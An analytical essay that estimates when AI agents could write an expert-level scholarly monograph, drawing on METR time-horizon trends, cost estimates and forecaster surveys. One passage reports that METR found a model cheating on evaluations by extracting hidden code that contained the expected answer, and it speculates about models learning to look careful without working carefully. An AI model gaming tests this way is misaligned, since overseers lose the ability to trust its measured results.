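Nobody appears to have published an account of using a current AI agent to write a social-science monograph. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, comes closest, with 26 Claude Code skills that cover social-science research from idea to submission, but these are for papers, not books. The labour historian Poy (2026), in *A small experiment in academic writing*, tested AI on his own specialism, early Argentine labour history, with texts much shorter than a chapter. A cheap model wrote 1,500 words on the subject that contained no glaring errors but were superficial, imprecise and often slightly misleading.

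Novelists and journalists have been less hesitant to have AI write whole books. For *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, Corn (2026) gave Claude a plot of a few sentences and received a fifteen-chapter novel within minutes. AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes an automated procedure that drafted, criticised and rewrote each chapter of three detective stories, at about $20 a book. The genre was supposed to be the only human input, but the person running the procedure had to step in when the point of view became inconsistent.

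A monograph would cost more than a novel because of the research, but probably not so much more that money explains the lack of a reported attempt. It would also be harder to judge. Corn could decide for himself whether his novel was any good, whereas someone who generated a book on housing policy would need to persuade specialists to read it. The lack of a reported attempt is therefore weak evidence that current agents would fail. Without one, any estimate of how well they would do has to rely on shorter work and older systems.

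### Why sales are no guide

AI can already produce books in large numbers. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) summarises research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Average quality fell, but they measured quality mainly by how many readers had rated each book, and nearly every monograph would score poorly on that measure.

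Sales are just as uninformative. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes a study of 14,419 self-published genre novels in which books with substantial AI text made up 20 per cent of titles and 12 per cent of unit sales. One of these books sold over 80,000 copies in a year, at least 200 times as many as a typical monograph. Coral Hart, who used chatbots to write 200 romances in a year, has reportedly sold about 50,000 copies in total, or 250 per title, which is about what a university press might expect to sell of a highly specialized scholarly book.

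### What the attempts add up to

The table shows each main attempt's autonomy level and how close it came to the publishable threshold. There is no good evidence that any of them reached it at the directed level or above.

| Work | Autonomy level | Threshold reached | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019) | Nearly full | Below publishable: no argument, some garbled text | Chemistry World, on the writing |
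| *Who Makes the NBA?* (2023) | Assisted | Untested: popular book | Its author and ordinary readers |
| *Hypnocracy* (2024–25) | Directed or assisted | Unclear: organiser's own press, familiar thesis | Critics and readers |
| Maynard's dissertation (2025) | Directed | Below publishable | Maynard |
| Futurebraining's workbook (undated) | Directed | Below publishable: abandoned | Its authors |
| *Prompt Thinking* (2026) | Directed or assisted | An academic publisher accepted it, but it is short | Polity Press |
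| *Suicide of a Nation* (2026) | Assisted, extent disputed | Below publishable: untraceable quotations | Journalists |
| *The Future of Truth* (2026) | Assisted | Below publishable: false quotations | The New York Times and people misquoted |
| Lambert's textbook (2026) | Assisted, under 1% AI text | Published, but as a textbook | Lambert and his publisher |

These are only the attempts that became public, and they are unlikely to be typical. Most people who get a bad manuscript from an AI system presumably delete it and tell nobody, so the public attempts make AI look better than it is.

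An author who got a good manuscript from AI might also keep quiet, because disclosing it could now lose them a book deal. *When bots write books*, in The Week, reports that an imprint of Macmillan dropped a deal worth more than $2 million for a crime novel by Jerry Falade after his agents raised concerns about AI. Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* over similar concerns. Falade says he used AI only for research, and Ballard blames an acquaintance who edited her book. A scholar has less money at stake but could lose their reputation, and some university presses would have to refuse the manuscript.

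*Hypnocracy* shows how such a book could escape notice. *L'Espresso* exposed it because its named author could not give an interview. If Colamedici had used his own name, the magazine would not have exposed it.

Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports on a dispute over *The AI Paradox*, a Princeton University Press book by Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden. Critics alleged that the book contained invented references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied fabrication and said she had made ordinary editing mistakes, and Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case. The dispute is not evidence that AI wrote any of the book.

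Software could uncover some of the hidden cases, if its makers' figures are right. Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, claims that its product wrongly flags only one text in 10,000. At that rate, a scan of the roughly 4,000 monographs that American university presses publish each year would most likely produce no false alarms. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would produce about 40, each putting an innocent scholar under suspicion. The scan would miss any book whose author took the argument from an AI system but wrote the sentences personally.

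## What do capability trends imply for the date?

One way to estimate the date is to extend a trend from other kinds of work. The best-known trend is in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, calls this length the time horizon.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are over a hundred, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time for each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

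*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for software tasks, which makes the 80 per cent horizon about a fifth of the 50 per cent one. A horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

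*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's horizon estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. A month later METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

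The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. A common estimate of the recent doubling time is four months.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It can find where an agent starts to fail only by using tasks that are too hard for the agent, and the best models fail few of the tasks it has. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The larger set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only five of those times were measured, and the rest are estimates.

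The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

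### From 16 hours to 4,000

Suppose a book takes 4,000 hours, which rounds up the earlier middle guess of 3,500. The number of doublings needed from 16 hours is

log₂(4,000 / 16) ≈ 8

Eight doublings starting in March 2026 would finish in late 2028 if each took four months, in late 2030 if each took seven, and in early 2034 if each took twelve. They would finish after 2036 only if they averaged more than about 16 months each, which is more than twice as long as doublings have taken since 2019.

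That is a large extrapolation, to 250 times the last measured horizon, but horizons grew nearly 2,000-fold in the little over three years between GPT-3.5 and Mythos Preview.

The estimate of hours hardly affects the date. A book that took 2,000 hours would require one fewer doubling, and one that took 6,000 would require about half a doubling more. Even the factor of 2.3 in the horizons equals only 1.2 doublings.

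A 50 per cent success rate arguably satisfies the claim, since a scholar who wrote a good book on every second attempt would have a fine career. A stricter test would require an 80 per cent success rate. By METR's average slope, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.2 hours. A book then needs 10.3 doublings, and the longest doubling time that meets the deadline falls to 12.5 months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours, which would reduce the requirement by a third of a doubling.

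### If horizons are shorter in social science

All this assumes that writing a monograph is like software engineering, only longer. METR's comparison of domains is the best available check, though it dates from July 2025 and covers nothing close to social science or long-form writing. Science questions, competition mathematics and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. Agents that operate a computer through the screen or web pages had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these grew about as fast, so the agents were roughly two years behind.

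Self-driving was the exception. The time horizon of Tesla's system doubled only 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that rate, a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would not reach 4,000 hours until 2039.

Nobody has published a time horizon for social science, so the table is based on the assumption that horizons there are 100 times shorter, the pessimistic end of METR's range for computer use. This adds 6.6 doublings.

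| Starting horizon, March 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | At 7 months | At 12 months | Longest doubling time that meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (software, 50% success) | 8.0 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 | Early 2034 | 16 months |
| 3.2 hours (software, 80%) | 10.3 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2036 | 12.5 months |
| 10 minutes (100 times shorter, 50%) | 14.6 | Early 2031 | Autumn 2034 | Late 2040 | 9 months |
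| 2 minutes (100 times shorter, 80%) | 16.9 | Late 2031 | Early 2036 | Early 2043 | 7.6 months |

Even with a hundredfold handicap, the claim holds if horizons keep doubling at either of the rates METR has found for software. If they double only every twelve months, the same handicap moves the date past the deadline at both success rates.

A horizon of ten minutes is clearly too low for some of the work. Claude extended Hall's study of postal voting, which had originally taken months, in under an hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that systems can also quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. The handicap may be too small for other parts, most obviously choosing a question worth a book. An average horizon for the whole job could hide a part that agents can't do at all.

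METR's own data show how that can happen. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third. Its 50% success rate at that length came largely from averaging tasks it could do with tasks it couldn't.

### What happens on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and most have a program that scores the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences that METR acknowledges, such as that there are no other people or agents to deal with and that mistakes have minor consequences. It concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can't do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones. But METR found that agents did worse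 on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

METR's human times also come from professionals who start each task without background, like new employees, whereas the 4,000 hours for a book assume a scholar who already knows the field. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster than METR's human times suggest. A tenfold correction would add 3.3 doublings.

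AI companies have begun to publish results for their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting METR's curve to these two bands at their geometric midpoints implies the following horizons.

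| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows give forecasts about 17 years apart. Starting from 2.2 hours, a book is 10.8 doublings away, which would take until spring 2031 at five months per doubling. Starting from 16 minutes, it is nearly 14 doublings away, which would take until 2048 at 19 months per doubling.

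The second row is fragile. It extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, and raising the October figure for the longer tasks from 35 to 37 per cent would cut the 80 per cent horizon to under 10 minutes. But Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. He estimates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than projections based on METR's chart. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those projections imply.

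One likely reason is that success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents fail at even short tasks of some kinds, their overall success rate can stay below 80 per cent while they succeed at longer and longer tasks of other kinds.

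Agents do even worse on professional work outside AI companies. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers eleven fields and requires agents to find what they need in realistic settings, sometimes among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks. In law, probably the field most like scholarship, every model scored zero.

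These scores may understate what the models can do. Safety filters stopped some models from doing tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and the start-ups that wrote the test sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit if current models look inadequate. An answer with a single serious error can also score zero, the same as a hopeless one. Still, writing a monograph resembles these tasks more than it resembles METR's, and agents that fail at nearly all of them are a long way from completing a 4,000-hour project.

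### Is a book one long task?

METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the work on a monograph consists of short tasks. An agent can summarise 450 sources or check 800 notes one at a time, or give each to a separate copy of itself.

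Under METR's curve, splitting the book into six equal chapters raises the horizon the system needs by almost one doubling. Each chapter takes 667 hours, which by itself would lower the horizon by 2.6 doublings. But all six have to succeed, and for an even chance of that, the system needs an 89 per cent chance on each chapter. That higher reliability raises the horizon by 3.5 doublings.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a different curve, in which an agent has the same risk of failing at each step. Splitting the work then makes no difference by itself, because six short tasks carry the same total risk as one long task. Under either curve, splitting helps only if the system can recognise a bad chapter and rewrite it. If half of all attempts succeed, each chapter takes two attempts on average.

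The argument is harder to divide, because a finding in one chapter can change the others. METR's example of a true long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Revising a monograph is much like this. The part of a book that can't be divided may therefore take well under 4,000 hours, since it excludes most of the reading and checking, but it probably takes much longer than any one chapter.

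### Training a model to judge

The training method Lambert described is a form of reinforcement learning in which developers reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. A monograph is an extreme case because scholars take a long time to judge it and disagree about its quality.

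In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its tests, and more open-ended ones that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that results are weaker where judgement counts. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, probably the METR task closest to judging a chapter of social theory. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

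Models have also improved on these tasks. METR calls the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the designs were "clearly below the bar". But nobody can convert this improvement into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A large AI company could easily afford to pay specialists for the missing feedback. One reading of a 90,000-word manuscript takes six hours, so 10,000 readings at $100 an hour would cost $6 million. The consistency and supply of expert judgement are bigger obstacles than money. Specialists' verdicts are so inconsistent that many of those readings would only average out noise, and fields with few specialists would struggle to provide 60,000 hours of reading. Developers are more likely to train models' judgement on profitable documents, such as consulting reports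 and legal briefs, and hope that it transfers to scholarship.

A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the task it is meant to test. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases. A model trained to write books that please reviewers might similarly learn to sound like a careful scholar faster than it learns to work carefully.

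### What one book would cost

An agent writing a monograph might read 60 million tokens and write 10 million. It could read the 15.9-million-word bibliography described earlier (about 21 million tokens) twice and have 18 million tokens left for reading its own notes and drafts. The 10 million tokens it writes would be more than 80 times the length of the book, which leaves plenty for hidden reasoning and abandoned chapters.

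According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, costs 20 per cent less per token than GPT-6 Astra. Its output should therefore cost $40 per million tokens instead of $50. Input is normally much cheaper. If it costs a fifth as much, or $8 per million, reading 60 million tokens would cost $480 and writing 10 million would cost $400, for a total of $880. Even if every token cost $40 per million, the total would be $2,800.

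This may be too low, because an agent resubmits much of its context at every step. An agent that took 5,000 steps with 200,000 tokens of context at each would process a billion tokens, which would cost $8,000 before any discount for repeated text. As another rough check, the GDPx tasks cost $16 to $54 each with the three best agents, so a book equivalent to 500 of them would cost about $8,000 to $27,000.

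None of these sums is much of an obstacle. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October 2026, at list prices. Archival scans and surveys would add to the cost of a book, as they do for human authors. Testing whether the system can write expert-level books would cost more than producing one, since the cheapest informative version of the blind comparison requires $186,000 of reading.

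### What could speed the trend up

Doubling times could shorten if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to measure this and reported on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead.

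If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would fall to 3.7 months. That is close to the recent doubling time of four months, which may already include part of the speed-up, so it would be a mistake to apply the speed-up to the four-month figure as well.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

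Even if METR is right, its finding applies to work that is easy to measure. Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress on benchmarks only doubled. Something that AI doesn't speed up must be limiting the pace, plausibly human judgement about which experiments to run. Faster AI research would help with monographs mainly if it produced a better way to train judgement. It could, because how to train judgement is a question for AI research.

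### What could slow it down

Growth in computing power could slow, because each further increase needs more chips, electricity and money than the last. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but compute was growing all along, and the longer trend probably depends on that growth. Some of the faster progress since 2024 may have come from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and companies can't keep raising reinforcement learning's share once it takes up much of the compute budget.

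Suppose growth slows, with horizons doubling every four months until the end of 2027 and every twelve months after that. A horizon that started at 16 hours would still reach 4,000 hours in autumn 2030. If horizons were 100 times shorter, they would reach that length in spring 2037, a few months after the decade ends.

Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi expects very fast progress in 2027 but accepts that a slowdown or pause would push back his predicted dates.

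A complete pause delays the date by roughly its own length, so a few weeks would make little difference. If horizons double every seven months, a pause would have to last about six years to move the software-based date past the end of 2036. If horizons in social science are 100 times shorter than in software, a little over two years would be enough.

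## What have forecasters said, and how far can they be trusted?

Extending the trends gives dates from 2028 to the 2040s, and choosing between them takes judgement. Nobody seems to have collected forecasts of when AI will write an expert-level scholarly book. The closest recorded forecasts are about essays, best-sellers, research papers and prize-winning books.

### AI researchers on essays, best-sellers and papers

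AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first, published in 2017, the researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2026 and a New York Times best-seller by 2049.

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 250 of whom answered each question about a task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. The essay, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution, had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The best-seller had to be a novel or short story good enough to make the list. Respondents thought the best-seller had better than even odds of being feasible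 within ten years, TIME (2024) reported. That puts the date for even odds at 2033 at the latest, 16 years earlier than in the first survey.

The essay is far easier to write than a monograph. The best-seller is easier in that fiction needs no sources or evidence, but it also has to appeal to a mass audience, which even a superb monograph may not do.

Another task in the 2023 survey is closer to scholarship. Given one sentence describing a question in machine learning, the AI would have to run a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept, without further human help. Like a scholarly book, the paper would need original findings, but it would be much shorter and a human would supply the question. Respondents expected only six of the survey's 39 tasks to take more than ten years, and this was one of them. They evidently thought research would be harder for AI than popular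 fiction, so they would probably have put a scholarly book after 2033 too.

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024, before most of the systems described here existed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

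### Best-sellers and journals on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where members make forecasts and are scored for accuracy. In *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), members predict when an AI-generated book will first appear on the best-seller list. In October 2025, the median forecast was 25 October 2029. On a separate question, members gave a 52 per cent chance that a book by a language model would make the list before 2030, which is consistent with that date.

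The forecast is partly about publishers, publicity and honesty. An AI-generated book could reach the list as a curiosity without being much good, while a brilliant one would count only if somebody revealed that AI had written it, and many authors have reasons to keep quiet.

Metaculus asks forecasters when an AI-written paper will first be published in one of the 50 highest-ranked scientific journals in Scimago, a ranking based on citations. In June 2026, the median date was 12 November 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from August 2026 to May 2030. An article is much shorter than a book, but these journals are more selective than most university presses. Many leading journals refuse to list an AI as an author, so an AI might write such a paper years before Metaculus could resolve the question.

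### A philosophy book and a bet

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that any user can create. In the market *AI generated philosophy book worth reading by the end of 2030*, one user asks whether AI can imitate Gaston Bachelard, a French philosopher who wrote five books on the psychoanalytic meaning of fire, water, earth and air. The user promises to ask the best affordable AI in December 2030 for two more books, on wood and metal, each as long as Bachelard's shortest. The user will then read them, check that they report real sources correctly, and decide whether they are interesting. In July 2025, traders gave the AI a 67 per cent chance of success.

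In most ways, this is easier than writing the book the claim describes. The market's creator supplies the subject, method and style, and Bachelard's shortest book is much shorter than a monograph. The AI has to find passages about wood, comment on them from a given angle, and interest one reader who already likes this sort of thing. The accuracy requirement is stricter than the claim's, since a comment on the market, apparently by its creator, says the AI should never hallucinate in the whole book.

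The most demanding forecast comes from a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by that date. One task is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" with little or no human involvement. This is harder than writing an expert-level scholarly book within a decade, because AI would have to write two very different kinds of book to a prize-winning standard, and do it nine years sooner. A prize-winning history might resemble a strong scholarly book, although juries also reward storytelling, which peer reviewers don't require.

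The bet has good rules for deciding what AI could do. A panel of judges will decide whether AI could do each task with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so AI doesn't fail a task merely because nobody has tried it.

In January 2025, forecasters gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning the bet, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That is not a forecast of the book task, because he could win even if AI fails at it. He can miss at most two of the ten tasks, so he needs AI to produce Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays or Nobel-level discoveries, but not all three.

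| Forecast | Latest value | Date of value | Forecasters | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling story (AI Impacts) | Even chance by 2033 at the latest | October 2023 | About 250 | Needs no evidence, but mass appeal |
| Machine-learning paper (AI Impacts) | Even chance after 2033 | October 2023 | About 250 | Easier: shorter, with a given question |
| AI-generated best-seller (Metaculus) | October 2029 | October 2025 | 99 | Lower quality would do, but needs sales and disclosure |
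| Paper in a top-50 journal (Metaculus) | November 2027 | June 2026 | 23 | Shorter, but more selective and needs credit |
| Book in Bachelard's manner (Manifold) | 67% by December 2030 | July 2025 | 46 | Easier, except on accuracy |
| Brundage wins the bet (Metaculus) | 17% by the end of 2027 | January 2025 | 54 | Book task is harder, but he could win without it |

### General forecasts as bounds

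Forecasts of AI in general can set a minimum probability for the claim, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also write scholarly books. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance of such machines at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28 per cent for 2036. In the latest survey, the 50 per cent date was 2042, which gives 34 per cent for 2036 if the 10 per cent date stays at 2027.

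A forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, implies a much higher minimum probability for the claim. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Anyone who accepts this forecast has to give the claim at least the same chance, and the claim allows nine more years.

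They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its automated ones at that point. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching either milestone would not establish that AI could write an expert-level social science book, because a system could be excellent at designing training runs but unable to contribute to research on rent control.

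The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more cautious. According to Portfolio, its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10 per cent. These figures are about how widely people will use AI, so they don't set a lower or upper limit on what it could write.

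### What came early and what came late

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. GPT-4 could write a respectable history essay in 2023, so that milestone probably came about three years earlier than forecast. Mathematics has moved faster still. The respondents in 2023 did not expect AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input until after 2047. By late November 2026, thezvi had reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This result may not meet the survey's condition because a mathematician took part, but it is far ahead of what most respondents expected.

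Other forecasts were too optimistic, or at least looked that way for several years. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, and for the automation of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons. Writing a best-seller was one of the few tasks they expected sooner.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in their own scenario. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. By November they thought that AI's contribution to speeding up AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario therefore overestimated the speed of measurable progress but underestimated AI's contribution to AI research, so its record can be used to defend or criticise it.

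The METR study of Anthropic surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the study implied. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

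Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters on how well they predicted 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, which was 16 months away in November 2026, the system would arrive between March 2028 and November 2030. Applying a rule about six-month promises to a 16-month target is a big stretch, and the record covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress.

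Results also depend on who scores the forecasts and what they score. Naam, whose estimates for OpenAI and Google were far below METR's trend, points out that influential forecasts imply AI that can do years of human work on its own by 2027. Todd and Naam could both be right if AI has exceeded expectations on tests but fallen short in office work.

AI's record in writing, the part most relevant to a scholarly book, is poor. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes AI as "still quite a bad long-form writer", although in the same 30 months it went from terrible to superhuman at mathematical problems. In November 2026, thezvi wrote that AI remained remarkably bad at writing. Both writers are impressed by AI's progress in general, so their opinion carries more weight here than a sceptic's would. Their judgements reflect only two people's taste, and neither was judging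 scholarship, but they are a reason to discount a forecast for AI in general before applying it to a book.

### How wording changes the date

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and when they would be better and cheaper at every occupation. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. In the latest survey, the gap was still 56 years.

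Using a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the gap between AI and humans in their own specialism had closed since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. If half the gap had closed in ten years, for example, the rest would take another ten. The median was 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations from the same survey in the same month.

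Even the form of the question affects the forecast. Some respondents had to name the year by which something would have a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others had to give its probability by a certain year. For machines that could do every task, the first form gave a date 17 years away and the second gave one 34 years away.

This matters here because the claim has a fixed date, the end of 2036. People asked for a probability by that date will probably sound more sceptical than they would if asked to name a year. A careful forecaster should answer both questions and try to explain any difference. If someone gives the claim a 30 per cent chance by 2036 but names 2033 as the year it becomes more likely than not, at least one of those answers is wrong.

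The published dates also depend on statistics. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then average the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the milestone being reached by year *t*, and *N* is the number of people. The survey's 50 per cent date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three people give a milestone probabilities of 90, 40 and 5 per cent by 2036. The average is 45 per cent and the median is 40, although one person thinks the milestone very likely and another thinks it very unlikely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

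Forecasters who build explicit models make choices of this kind too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He did so partly because of new data, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he cut the 80 per cent time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. The horizon needed for a scholarly book is at least as uncertain.

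### Why thin markets mislead

The markets on AI authorship are far smaller than those with thousands of participants, where others can correct any one person's mistakes. Between July and October 2025, the median date on the Metaculus best-seller question moved seven months later, from March to October 2029, although the number of forecasters rose only from 98 to 99. Existing forecasters may have changed their minds for good reasons, but someone who saw only the two dates could easily mistake a few people's revisions for news about AI.

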